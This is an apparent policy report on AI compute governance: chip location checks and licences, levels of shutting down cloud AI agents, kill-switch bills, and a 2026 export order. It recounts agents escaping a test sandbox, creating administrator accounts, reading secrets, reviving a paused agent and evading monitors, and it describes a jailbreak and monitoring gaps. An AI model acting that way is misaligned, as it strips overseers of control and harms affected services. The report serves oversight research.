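- **Speculative:** it is an idea without a clear way to build it.

In April 2026, no version of a location check, a limit on linking chips or an expiring licence had the top grade.

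### Location checks

Smugglers get around the US export controls on AI chips by buying the chips legally in a third country and shipping them to China. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes shell companies in places such as Malaysia that relabel the chips, ship them on and then disappear. Shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000. A location check would show whether a chip is still in the country it was approved for.

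The most developed method combines attestation with the speed of light. A "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it and sends it back. Light covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, and no signal is faster, so:

greatest possible distance = 300 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

If a server in Singapore receives the answer after 4 milliseconds, the chip is within 600 kilometres. It can't be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, because an answer from there would take at least 17 milliseconds. The operator can make the chip look farther away by delaying the answer, but not nearer. Because the chip signs its answer, another computer close to the server can't answer in its place.

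Signals travel through cables and switches much more slowly than light in a vacuum, so even a chip that replies without deliberate delay looks farther away than it is. Timing its replies to several servers narrows down its location. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that the accuracy is about 20 miles at best. That is enough to tell Malaysia from mainland China, though not always Malaysia from Singapore.

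The manufacturer supplies the chip's key. Whoever runs the landmark servers, whether a company or a government, learns where the chips are. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports an estimate by Brass and Aarne that several dozen servers would be enough and would cost less than $1 million over several years. Researchers have demonstrated this way of locating chips on H100s. A version built into the hardware that could withstand determined tampering still needs research.

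Nvidia itself announced on 30 November 2026 that it would require location checks. Neoclouds (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States will have to use its Fleet Intelligence software. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the software already monitored more than 100,000 data centre GPUs, though Colossus 1 alone has more than twice that many. The location data will support inspections by the US export control bureau, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, but Nvidia has not disclosed when the requirement will start, how it will be enforced or what the penalties will be.

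A location check doesn't stop a Chinese company from renting chips in Malaysia over the network, because those chips are where they should be. The US Commerce Department addressed such rentals separately in November 2026. Martin reports that companies now need a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil.

### The Chip Security Act

The US Congress may soon require chip tracking. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and members of both parties sponsored a version in the House of Representatives. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it, and the Senate included it in its version of the annual defence bill. In November 2026 the Trump administration was discussing the measure with lawmakers but had not endorsed it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

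On 3 December 2026, the last lawmaker whose consent was needed agreed to include the act in the final defence package. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, attributes this to people familiar with the negotiations. Congress had yet to vote on the package, but it has passed one every year for half a century, so the act was likely to become law.

The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Chipmakers would also have to notify the government if they suspected that chips had reached forbidden users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. None of the reported provisions would let anyone turn a chip off. But the version the House committee passed would also require the Commerce Department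 to study further safeguards, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. That study could lead to proposals for stronger controls.

Nvidia and other companies in an industry group had argued that chip tracking was untested and possibly infeasible. The H100 demonstration had already weakened that claim, and Nvidia gave up most of it by promoting its own tracking software to Congress.

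### Limits on linking chips

Limiting how fast chips can communicate with each other would leave each chip running at full speed but make it hard to combine thousands of them to train a leading model. The US export control bureau once asked for comments on such a rule. Under that rule, chips inside an approved group, or pod, could communicate freely, but their connections to chips outside it would have to stay below one gigabyte per second.

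A full set of updates for a model with 100 billion two-byte weights takes up 200 gigabytes. One exchange over a single connection at the limit would take 200 seconds, while chips in a large training run may exchange results about once a second. A pod with many outside connections could split the data among them, so the slowdown might be much smaller. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no published analysis of which limit would stop the largest training runs but still allow ordinary scientific computing.

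Training methods that send less data between sites could make the limit useless. The experiments that cut this traffic about 500-fold used small models, but the same reduction would cut the 200 seconds to 0.4. Startups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds.

The manufacturer, acting under government rules, would probably approve the list of chips in a pod and so hold the key. Fast connections between neighbouring chips exist today, but no chip enforces a boundary around a pod, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* calls the idea speculative. Limiting the size of clusters through the network equipment around the chips would be easier, but that equipment belongs to the data centre's owner.

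### Licences that expire

A licensed chip would have an allowance of computation that shrinks as the chip works. To refill the allowance, the chip produces a random number and an authority signs a new licence for that number, so nobody can reuse an old licence. If the authority doesn't renew the licence, the chip stops or slows down. In one scheme from the research organisation RAND, it would fall to 1% of its normal speed, so a 90-day training run would take almost 25 years.

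The most detailed design, by Petrie, spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Each block checks the licence independently and controls some circuitry that the chip needs. Ten thousand blocks of at most 40,000 transistors each would use at most 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. Another design puts a separate "guarantee processor" in a sealed case and routes everything that enters or leaves the AI chip through it. This design is easier to protect from tampering, but the control stops working if that one processor fails or is compromised by an attacker. The design might also slow the chip down, and nobody has published by how much.

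Some of the parts needed for such chips already exist. The H100 can sign reports and count its operations, though engineers built the counters to find faults and did not protect them against a dishonest owner. Intel sells a service that unlocks features of a processor after purchase. But no one has built a working prototype of a chip licence secure enough for a government to rely on, so *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* puts licences in the third grade.

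The authority with the signing key could be a regulator, the manufacturer or a group of governments. It could combine the licence with a location check so that chips run only in approved places. It could also decide whether a data centre on the other side of the world keeps working.

Even an honest authority could cause harm by accident. During Amazon's October 2025 outage, customers couldn't reliably start new machines because a program had failed to renew its leases on healthy servers. Licensed chips would carry the same risk worldwide. A longer licence period would give engineers more time for repairs, but also let smugglers use the chips for longer.

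### Nvidia's objection and the replies to it

Nvidia published its case against built-in controls, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, in English and Chinese in August 2025. Chinese regulators had just summoned its executives over suspected tracking functions in its H20 chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*. Nvidia called a hardwired kill switch "a permanent flaw beyond user control". A customer can remove bad software, but not a circuit. Hackers can also look for a switch built for an authority to use, and Nvidia's chips run in medical scanners and air traffic radar.

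Nvidia's example is the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US government introduced in 1993 with a backdoor for its own agencies. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and people distrusted any product that contained it. Nvidia did not object to software that users install voluntarily and control themselves.

One reply is that Nvidia's objection treats different mechanisms as the same. A location check reads a signed answer and cannot stop the chip, and it uses an identity feature that Nvidia already builds in for commercial reasons. Nvidia's tracking software is no longer voluntary for neoclouds outside the United States, so the company has moved away from part of its argument, though the tool is software and not a circuit.

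Supporters of licences can also answer the charge of secrecy. Buyers would know about the licence before they paid. Petrie and colleagues recommend open-source components so that the public could inspect the design of the guarantee processor. They also propose that several governments share control, so that a thief would have to steal more than one key.

These replies don't answer the "permanent" part of Nvidia's argument. Petrie's design stores the authority's public key in memory that nobody can change. If someone stole the matching secret key, they could issue licences for every chip already sold, and the authority could not cancel those licences. Owners would also have to replace the hardware if researchers found a weakness in the signature method. Nvidia's argument therefore still has force for licences, although the company has a commercial interest in selling chips with few restrictions.

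### What Nvidia's Sentry does

In September 2026 Nvidia announced its own safety mechanism, Sentry, which monitors AI agents from a BlueField-4, a separate processor that handles a server's data traffic. According to Nvidia, Sentry inspects an agent's requests and the responses, checks the agent's identity, and isolates and stops it within milliseconds if it tries to cross its boundaries. Nvidia says that agents and attackers cannot see Sentry. A companion program, OpenShell, sets the boundaries on the processor where the agent runs and permits nothing by default.

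Sentry acts on agents and leaves the AI chip running, though some headlines called it a kill switch. Gulf News' *Nvidia builds hardware ‘kill switch’ to stop AI agents that go rogue* describes it more accurately as a safety net. Sentry is a reference design for other companies to build from, and Nvidia's announcement gives download details only for the software.

Sentry fits Nvidia's 2025 position because the company that runs the machines sets the rules. It can therefore only be as good as those rules. OpenAI's agents got out in July 2026 through a software store that they had permission to use, so a watchdog would have had to recognise that they were misusing a permitted route. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* discusses whether the vendor or the customer's head of technology should be able to stop an agent inside business software. Sentry doesn't settle this in general,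 since either of them might operate the machines. Sentry also makes users depend on a single company for both the machines and their guard, as the title of Schilling (2026), *NVIDIA überwacht NVIDIA* ("Nvidia monitors Nvidia"), suggests.

### Who controls the keyholders

All these mechanisms move trust from the owner of a machine to the holder of a key. For attestation, the key holder is mainly the manufacturer, which for the most advanced chips is usually Nvidia. Nvidia is a US company that must obey US law, so a hospital in Brazil that relies on a signed report also relies on the US government not to interfere with it.

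With licences, the keyholder could stop other people's work. Sastry and colleagues discuss dividing this power by requiring several parties to sign before a large training run can start. If five governments hold keys and all five must sign, any one of them can block a run, and losing one key blocks every run. If three signatures are enough, the system survives the loss of two keys, but three allied governments can block the other two governments' runs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* calls shared control speculative. Nobody has built a prototype or settled who chooses the signatories and what happens if a signatory doesn't respond.

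Many governments would probably reject a system that let a rival disable their computers. They could buy chips without it, if anyone made them, or try to develop their own.

Sastry and colleagues recommend limiting controls on compute to risks serious enough to justify acting before any harm occurs, and regularly reviewing which technology the controls cover. A court or parliament can impose such limits on an authority in its own country. But if the US government withheld a licence and a data centre in Brazil shut down as a result, a hospital that rented machines there could complain only to its provider, which could not issue the licence. The hospital's patients would have no vote in the United States.

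## Shutting down a system that runs in the cloud

Anyone who wants to stop an AI system in the cloud has to use the controls that customers, developers and providers already have, because no government can yet stop chips remotely by withholding a licence. Most of these controls work quickly once somebody decides to use them. In the incidents of July 2026, people spent most of the delay finding out that something was wrong and deciding what to do.

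### Six levels of shutdown

Suppose a freight company uses an AI agent to book trucks. An AI developer runs the agent's model on machines rented from a cloud provider. One Saturday night the agent starts cancelling bookings that it should keep.

Telling an agent to stop works only if the model complies. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* explains that an agent consists of a model and a "harness", the software that connects the model to files, accounts and tools. While the harness stays connected, the agent can keep acting even after it has agreed to stop. People can stop an agent reliably by taking away something it needs, which they can do at six levels.

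| Level | Who can stop it | Time for the stop itself | What else stops | What can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One request | Software of the customer or the developer | Seconds or less | Nothing | The agent sends another request |
| The agent's credentials | The customer's administrators | Seconds to minutes, unless a token stays valid until it expires | Other programs that share the credential | A second credential, or one the agent created itself |
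| The customer's account | The provider, or the customer's top administrators | Minutes | All the customer's other work in that account | Another account, perhaps with another provider |
| The model | The developer, or a provider that hosts it | Minutes to an hour, if the order must reach many regions | The work of every customer who uses the model | A copy of the weights on other machines |
| The cluster | The provider, or a customer who rents all of it | Minutes to hours | Every job on the cluster | Software that restarts the jobs elsewhere |
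| The building's power | Site staff | Minutes, because batteries and generators must stop too | Every customer in the building | A backup in another region |

The times are rough and assume that somebody has already decided to shut the system down. As an example of the delay for a whole service, engineers needed about forty minutes during Google's June 2025 outage to prepare a switch and send it to every region.

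The freight company controls only its own part of the system. *The AI Kill Switch Is Still a Human With 30 Minutes* (Goryachev, 2026) points out that a company whose agent runs on someone else's model can revoke the agent's credentials and take it offline, but has no control over the model itself. Goryachev, who advises organisations on AI governance, recommends that, before signing a contract, companies settle which shutdown decisions belong to the vendor.

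Some products cover the first three levels. MuleSoft, a Salesforce subsidiary, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that lets an operator halt a request, a session, an agent or a company's whole account. It then blocks the credentials the agent needs. According to Axios, the company claims that the shutdown works even if the agent tries to evade it. That is plausible for the credentials the product manages, but an agent with administrator rights can create other credentials. In July, OpenAI had to remove 22 administrator accounts that models had created.

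Work that an agent has started may also continue after the agent is stopped. A-Team Insight's *Why an AI ‘Kill Switch’ Is Harder Than It Sounds*, an article for financial firms, mentions jobs the agent has already launched and instructions it has passed to other services. If the freight agent has put 400 cancellations in a queue, the booking software will keep sending them after the model has stopped, so someone has to freeze the queue as well.

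At the lower levels, the software that keeps services reliable obstructs a shutdown because it treats a deliberate stop as a fault. When machines disappear, it restarts their jobs on other machines, and when a building loses power, it redirects traffic to another region. Financial firms pay for this resilience. An operator who wants a job to stay stopped must first disable the automatic restart.

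Disabling the control plane would be a poor way to contain an agent. During Amazon's outage in October 2025, machines that were already running kept working while customers struggled to start new ones. An agent on a running machine could have kept working too, and the provider would have lost its usual way of deleting that machine.

### How long a stop takes

The time between the first harmful act and the end of the harm has four parts:

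total delay = detection + verification + decision + execution

First, a person or a program has to detect a problem and raise an alarm, and the alarm has to be verified. Then somebody with authority has to decide what to stop, and somebody has to carry out the decision everywhere the system runs.

Two episodes in July 2026 show how large these parts can be. OpenAI's agents ran commands on Hugging Face's servers from 11 July. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July, and by 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model that did most of the damage. With dates that are accurate only to the day, this gives:

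9 days for detection + up to 5 days for everything else = up to 14 days

OpenAI later found one more version from the same family and shut it down on 29 July. The attack had ended long before, because Hugging Face had contained it without help. But Hugging Face could only expel the agents from its own servers. OpenAI could have stopped them at the source, though it did not know that it needed to.

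On 19 July, when agents took over one of OpenAI's own clusters, a monitoring tool raised the alarm at 12:03. Staff began to stop the test runs at 17:37, so verification and decision together took 5 hours and 34 minutes. Execution took more than six hours, ending early on 20 July when staff finished removing the agents' administrator accounts. Before staff began to stop the runs, the agents had already read 956 secrets and gained full control of a machine.

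OpenAI has since set a time limit for checking alerts. On 10 August, 31 members of Congress sent the company more than 23 questions about the incident, due by 24 August, and OpenAI replied on 2 September. According to Goryachev, OpenAI wrote that automatic alerts go to researchers and security engineers, who have 30 minutes to verify them. Axios adds that responders must pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within that time.

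On 19 July, this rule would have required a pause by 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the secrets. It would have made almost no difference to the attack on Hugging Face, because nobody at OpenAI had an alert to verify. Thirty minutes is about 0.2% of that nine-day delay, most of which was due to slow detection. Faster decisions would have helped only if monitoring had been better.

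The requirement to pause by default may matter more than the number of minutes. On 27 June, on-call staff let a suspicious test continue after an alert. Under the new rule, staff can still misjudge an alert, but they can no longer let a suspicious run continue just because they are undecided.

The thirty minutes is also only part of the total time from the first alert until an agent has stopped, which OpenAI has not published. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who helped lead the inquiry, criticised the company for being unwilling to give the members what they had asked for.

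It is uncertain how much detection can improve. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before the breach, but it made this estimate in hindsight, after studying the case. Anthropic published weaker results for its own monitoring in a report on the risks of Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026. It designed 40 simulated attacks and ran the monitoring on them ten times. The monitoring caught 8 attacks every time, 12 some of the time and 20 never, according to figures in Axios. Those 20 would have gone undetected until somebody noticed the damage.

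Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular recommends credentials that expire, so that agents "don't operate in perpetuity", as he told IT Brew. If a person must renew the freight agent's credential every hour, the agent loses access within an hour of the last renewal, even if nobody has noticed a problem. This safeguard fails if software renews the credential automatically or the agent finds another one.

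OpenAI told Congress that its end goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". These would remove the steps in which a person verifies an alarm and decides whether to act, so nobody could recognise a false alarm before the shutdown. A monitor that checked 20,000 agent runs a day and wrongly flagged one in 2,000 would stop ten legitimate runs daily. A research laboratory would lose a few hours of computing, but a hospital might lose a service it needs. Automatic health checks raised the same kind of false alarm during Amazon's outage.

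### The AI Kill Switch Act

OpenAI chose its 30-minute rule itself and can change it. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would legally require the ability to shut a system down. Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack.

The bill applies to AI systems whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices. It covers companies that operate such a system, offer it to others over a network, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, counting affiliates. It exempts purely personal, academic and non-commercial uses.

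These companies would have to be able to stop the model's inference, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security would set the details through the agency responsible for cybersecurity. The Secretary would also have to consider requiring milder options, such as slowing the model, reducing its computing power, or moving customers to an earlier version.

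The Secretary could order a company to act after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

- Someone or something sabotages a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage.
- The system conceals an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
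- The system gets out of control, for example by pursuing a goal nobody intended or gaining unauthorised access to its own weights.

The government could act before anyone died, since the third and fourth kinds require no damage. It would first have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, and its order would have to be proportionate to the nature and urgency of the incident.

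The bill might not have covered the July attack, because it excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the agents were taking a structured test. The government could argue that the exclusion ended when the agents left the sandbox, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment. OpenAI could reply that this was "other structured testing", which the bill does not define. The bill is also harder to apply to the research model, because OpenAI never sold it and so earned nothing from it directly. The Secretary could revise which companies and systems the bill covers, but not what counts as an incident.

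A company that receives a shutdown order under the bill must comply as soon as practicable, preserve the model's weights and records, notify users where possible, and confirm that it has complied. Officials then check that it has. Preserving the weights protects the company's investment and keeps evidence, but it also makes the shutdown reversible, so the company must guard the stopped model against anyone who wants to restart it.

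The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force meanwhile. The Secretary has five days to answer, and if the Secretary doesn't answer, the request is refused. A company that uses all 48 hours may be offline for a week before it gets an answer. It can also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. If the order stops the model behind the freight company's bookings, the freight company may get a notice, but the bill gives customers no way to object.

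A company that defied an order could be fined up to $20 million a day. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue from its model, or about $1.4 million a day, the largest fine would be almost 15 times its daily revenue. If the model brought in more than $7.3 billion a year, daily revenue would exceed the largest fine. The Attorney General could also go to court.

The bill does little to improve detection. Companies must report an incident within 15 days of learning of it. If the bill had applied in July, OpenAI would have had until 4 August to report an attack that began on 11 July. The government could act sooner only if it heard from someone else, as the FBI did from Hugging Face.

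The bill went to the House Committee on Homeland Security. PolicyRisk, a website that tracks legislation, shows new sponsors from both parties up to 5 October 2026 but no recorded votes.

### The Senate bill, the UK amendment and the EU's powers

Senator John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, proposed a simpler rule in his AI Emergency Button Act. Anyone who sells an advanced AI model in the United States would have to give it a kill switch. The company would decide when to use the switch, so there would be no government order to appeal. Companies would have to be able to stop their models, but they could choose not to when stopping is expensive.

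On 16 September, Kennedy asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, blocked it. According to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Paul objected that such an open-ended duty might reach search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into prescription analysis. He proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks instead. Kennedy refused because he thought another study would only cause delay.

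Neither bill looked likely to pass. Everett and Gold (2026) report in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that Kennedy called an AI bill impossible before the November midterm elections and probably in the session after them. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, cites Associated Press interviews in which members of both parties expected no progress.

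British members of Parliament have proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would allow regulations under which a government minister, the Secretary of State, could order the shutdown of a data centre, or of AI systems that a data centre uses or deploys. The minister could use this power only as a last resort, in an "AI security or operational emergency". How the power worked would depend largely on the regulations, which would presumably have to define an emergency and set out who may appeal. As of May 2026, the government had not endorsed the amendment and the House of Commons had not considered it.

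Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to ask a developer to restrict a general-purpose model or withdraw it from the EU market, under Article 93 of the AI Act. This power governs whether a model can stay on sale, but it doesn't give the office a way to stop a runaway agent, and a model withdrawn from Europe can keep running elsewhere.

### Objections to a legal kill switch

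One objection is that the switch will fail when people need it most. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) opens with an AI changing the passwords on its own servers and locking out its controllers. It dismisses the House bill as a response to science fiction. Semafor takes the danger more seriously, reporting that models have already been caught trying to copy themselves, hide their motives and disable the switch.

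The July events partly support this objection. Agents became administrators of a cluster and read secrets, including some that belonged to the monitoring tool. But they did not lock out the staff, who removed the accounts and rebuilt the cluster. A shutdown switch that shares credentials with the system it controls may fail along with it, so the switch should be out of the agent's reach. The House bill requires companies to maintain the ability to stop a model, but leaves it to later rules whether that ability must be independent of the model's own machines.

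Other critics worry that human attackers could use a stop mechanism to cut off a service. Nvidia makes this argument against switches built into chips. The argument is weaker against the House bill, which, according to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, does not give the government access to companies' servers or create a universal switch. An attacker would have to break into each company separately. Developers can already turn off their own models, so the bill would mostly require them to keep that ability. Still, a faster stop mechanism would also let an intruder shut down a service faster. A developer can require two people to approve a shutdown, but that slows the decision in a real emergency.

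Damage to bystanders is harder to avoid. *A-Team Insight* warns that trading, settlement and risk systems may depend on the same data centre, so a shutdown aimed at one dangerous system could interrupt many lawful ones. Amazon's outage of October 2025 lasted about fourteen and a half hours in one region, and a minister who ordered a large data centre to shut down might cause similar disruption. The dangerous system might also have moved to another region before the shutdown. *A-Team Insight* expects an order to shut down a building to work against a system that runs in one place in Britain, but to fail against one with backups abroad.

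The sponsors reply that they want to avoid this disruption. Lieu describes the House bill as "restrict first, shut down only when nothing less will do." But while the text requires an order to be proportionate, it does not say that the Secretary must try milder measures first. The Secretary must also weigh the risk to critical infrastructure when setting the rules. Moving customers to an earlier version of a model would also reduce the disruption, provided the earlier version doesn't have the same fault.

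Lieu also argues that an emergency is the wrong time to invent a procedure. This is a strong argument for deciding in advance who may give an order and how a company can challenge it, but it doesn't show that this particular test or official is the right one.

Supporters also say that shutdown mechanisms are good for business. In a statement from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, one supporter predicts that developers who can shut down their agents will release products faster and win customers from competitors who can't. If so, many developers would build good shutdown mechanisms without a law. The law matters for developers who see no profit in these mechanisms, or who would rather not use them when millions of paying customers depend on the model.

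Some security specialists prefer to limit what agents can do before an emergency. Jason Rebholz, who runs the security company Evoke, thinks a universal switch is close to impossible and advises companies to control their own agents and keep outside ones away. In the same IT Brew article, Sherlock recommends giving every agent its own identity, separate from that of the person who started it, and only the permissions its task requires. An administrator can then stop one agent by revoking its identity, without affecting anyone else. Sherlock would also route each agent's activity through a gateway that checks for warning signs, such as repeated denials of permission. Administrators would still need a way to stop agents, because agents can misuse permissions they legitimately have, as they did with OpenAI's software store.

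### Shutdown drills

The House bill requires companies to maintain the ability to shut a system down, but it does not require them to practise doing so. Emergency routes can fail when people need them, as the bypass on Amazon's support site did in October 2025.

Homeland Security Newswire proposes "stand-down drills" for AI agents. In a drill, an organisation tells an agent to stop, then checks that it can no longer reach any systems and has stopped all activity. The organisation should not give an agent access until it passes. The drill must also include agents working together, because testing agents singly can miss what a group can do. In July, for example, one of OpenAI's agents got a paused agent working again.

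Goryachev would ask an organisation who may stop an agent outside business hours and when it last tested the whole process. He observes that most organisations can name a policy but not the date of their last test. He wants companies to measure, in a real test, how many minutes it takes to stop an agent after an alert.

For the freight company, a drill might go like this:

1. Without warning the night staff, a manager sets an agent to work on a copy of the booking system and makes it cancel harmless test bookings.
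2. The manager notes when the monitoring raises an alarm, when somebody confirms it, when somebody decides to act, and when the last cancellation goes out.
3. The staff check whether the agent's credentials still work anywhere and whether cancellations remain in a queue.
4. The next day they check again, in case software has restarted the agent.

Measuring each part of the delay separately, as in the second step, shows where the company should invest. The fourth step is easy to neglect. In July, OpenAI took its compromised software store offline and rebuilt it, but agents started a new message board there within days.

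Drills measure detection poorly when staff know what to look for. A model might also recognise the test and behave better than it otherwise would, so checking that its credentials have stopped working gives more reliable evidence than the model's own confirmation. A company will hesitate to practise on a service that customers are using, but a copy may lack the forgotten connections that cause trouble in the real one.

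### Proposals for a coordinated halt

Some researchers and campaigners want to be able to stop the development of dangerous models everywhere at once. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a "Compute Pause Button", a set of agreements and controls that would together prevent anyone from training a model with more than a fixed amount of computation. One author works for PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in AI development, and most of the others are independent.

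Al Ramiah and colleagues choose computation as the trigger because it can be counted before a model exists. Tests of a model's dangerous abilities come later and find only the dangers that testers thought to look for. But developers keep learning to get the same performance from less computation, so a fixed limit becomes too high as more capable models fall below it. The paper suggests using broad tests of ability to adjust the limit. If it were 10<sup>26</sup> operations and a new model matched the best older ones with a quarter of their computation, a panel of experts might lower it to 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup>. The paper does not specify which tests the panel should use.

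The pause would rest on three supports:

- **Technical controls:** chips that cap the computation they perform, need a licence or work only in approved groups.
- **Traceability:** a worldwide register of chips, with checks on who buys and uses them.
- **Regulation:** export controls and limits on how many chips manufacturers may produce.

Al Ramiah and colleagues compare administering the scheme to taxation. A tax code sets the rates, employers withhold tax before they pay wages, and auditors later look for fraud. Similarly, governments would agree on a limit, licences and customer checks would block most violations in advance, and inspectors would examine supply chains and computing records. Each part relies on the others. Without inspections, for instance, a country could sign the agreement and train a forbidden model in secret.

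The paper compares the three supports to the legs of a tripod, which is likely to collapse if one is missing. This is a problem for the proposal because the technical leg hardly exists yet. The paper also cites a forecast that developers could cross dangerous thresholds in 2027 or 2028, but governable chips would not start to matter until mid-2032 at the earliest, even if work on them began in January 2027. If both estimates are right, the chips would come at least three and a half years too late. Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that some mechanisms are not ready and that they cannot take political will for granted.

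An earlier halt would have to rely on people. Governments could order the few providers with large enough clusters to stop training above the limit, and send inspectors to check. This would resemble arms control, and the paper draws on nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. Inspectors could find the largest sites by their power supply, but they would find it harder to recognise a training run split among many smaller sites. Each government would also have to trust that its rivals had stopped, since a country that cheated for a few months might gain a lead.

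A pause in training would leave finished models running. A limit on new training runs would not have stopped many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because they used GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale. The House bill deals with models that companies already sell, but it would let a developer keep training a more capable model while an older one is switched off.

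## When governments, providers and customers give conflicting orders

In June 2026 the US government cut off customers worldwide from two finished AI models within hours. The Department of Commerce sent the developer a letter and the developer's staff withdrew the models, so the government needed no kill switch or access to the machines. The data centres were working normally, but the people with a claim to give orders wanted opposite things. A control plane that checks credentials has no way to resolve such a conflict, because credentials don't establish whose claim is better.

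### The export order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic had released the two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, three days earlier. They share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic limited it to a small number of trusted partners doing defensive security work.

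At 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it, until further notice, to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model, anywhere in the world. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's report, adds that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

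The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone, including American customers to whom the order did not apply. Its older models kept working. Anthropic complied with the order but objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that a "narrow potential jailbreak" (a way around a model's safeguards) was no reason to recall a product available to hundreds of millions of people.

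The legal power came from export law. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, says the likely instrument was an "is informed" letter, which lets Commerce impose a licence requirement on one company immediately and without public consultation. Commerce had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls this letter's breadth unprecedented because it covered every foreigner in the world rather than a few named buyers. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one. The State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications, but they don't have to approve a letter that creates the need for a licence.

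### Is using a model an export?

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, finds the legal basis plausible but uncertain, because it depends on what Commerce meant to control.

- **The weights.** These are the clearest case of a technology that someone could export. But they never leave Anthropic's servers when a customer uses the model, so a control on them would affect only foreign employees who work with them, perhaps including some of the researchers needed to fix the fault.
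- **Dangerous answers.** Export law covers information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and that might include instructions for a cyberattack. Whether this justifies a ban on all foreign use depends on how well Anthropic's filters block such answers.
- **Any use at all.** The order had this effect, and it is the hardest reading to defend. Export controls have not traditionally applied to foreigners who use American software over a network. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend them to remote access, which it would hardly have needed to do if they already applied.

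Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* develops the third point further. Giving a foreigner inside the United States controlled technology counts as an export only if it is a "release". In 2016 the Commerce Department explained that potential access alone is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. A Fable user sends a question and gets an answer, but never sees the weights or the source code.

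Commerce could reply that foreign rivals copy American models through distillation, in which they ask a model a huge number of questions and train their own on the answers. The essay compares this to reconstructing a program from its object code, the machine-readable form. Export law exempts object code from the rule on releases to foreigners in the United States, even though a patient engineer can use it to reconstruct much of the source code. If that doesn't count as a release, it is hard to see why distillation should. The essay also found it odd that Lutnick restricted a model for all foreigners by citing a rule about military intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China.

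### A dispute about facts that nobody could check

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify weaknesses in software. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a weakness. The government learned of the fault through Amazon, which is also a major investor in Anthropic and rents computing power to it. S&P Global mentions a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. Kessler would neither confirm nor deny this. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks.

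David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, called the finding grave. In his account, which Rozenshtein relays, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and imposed export controls only when Anthropic refused. Anthropic said the weaknesses were minor and already known. It later tested other models, including several less capable than Fable 5, and all of them could produce the same demonstration.

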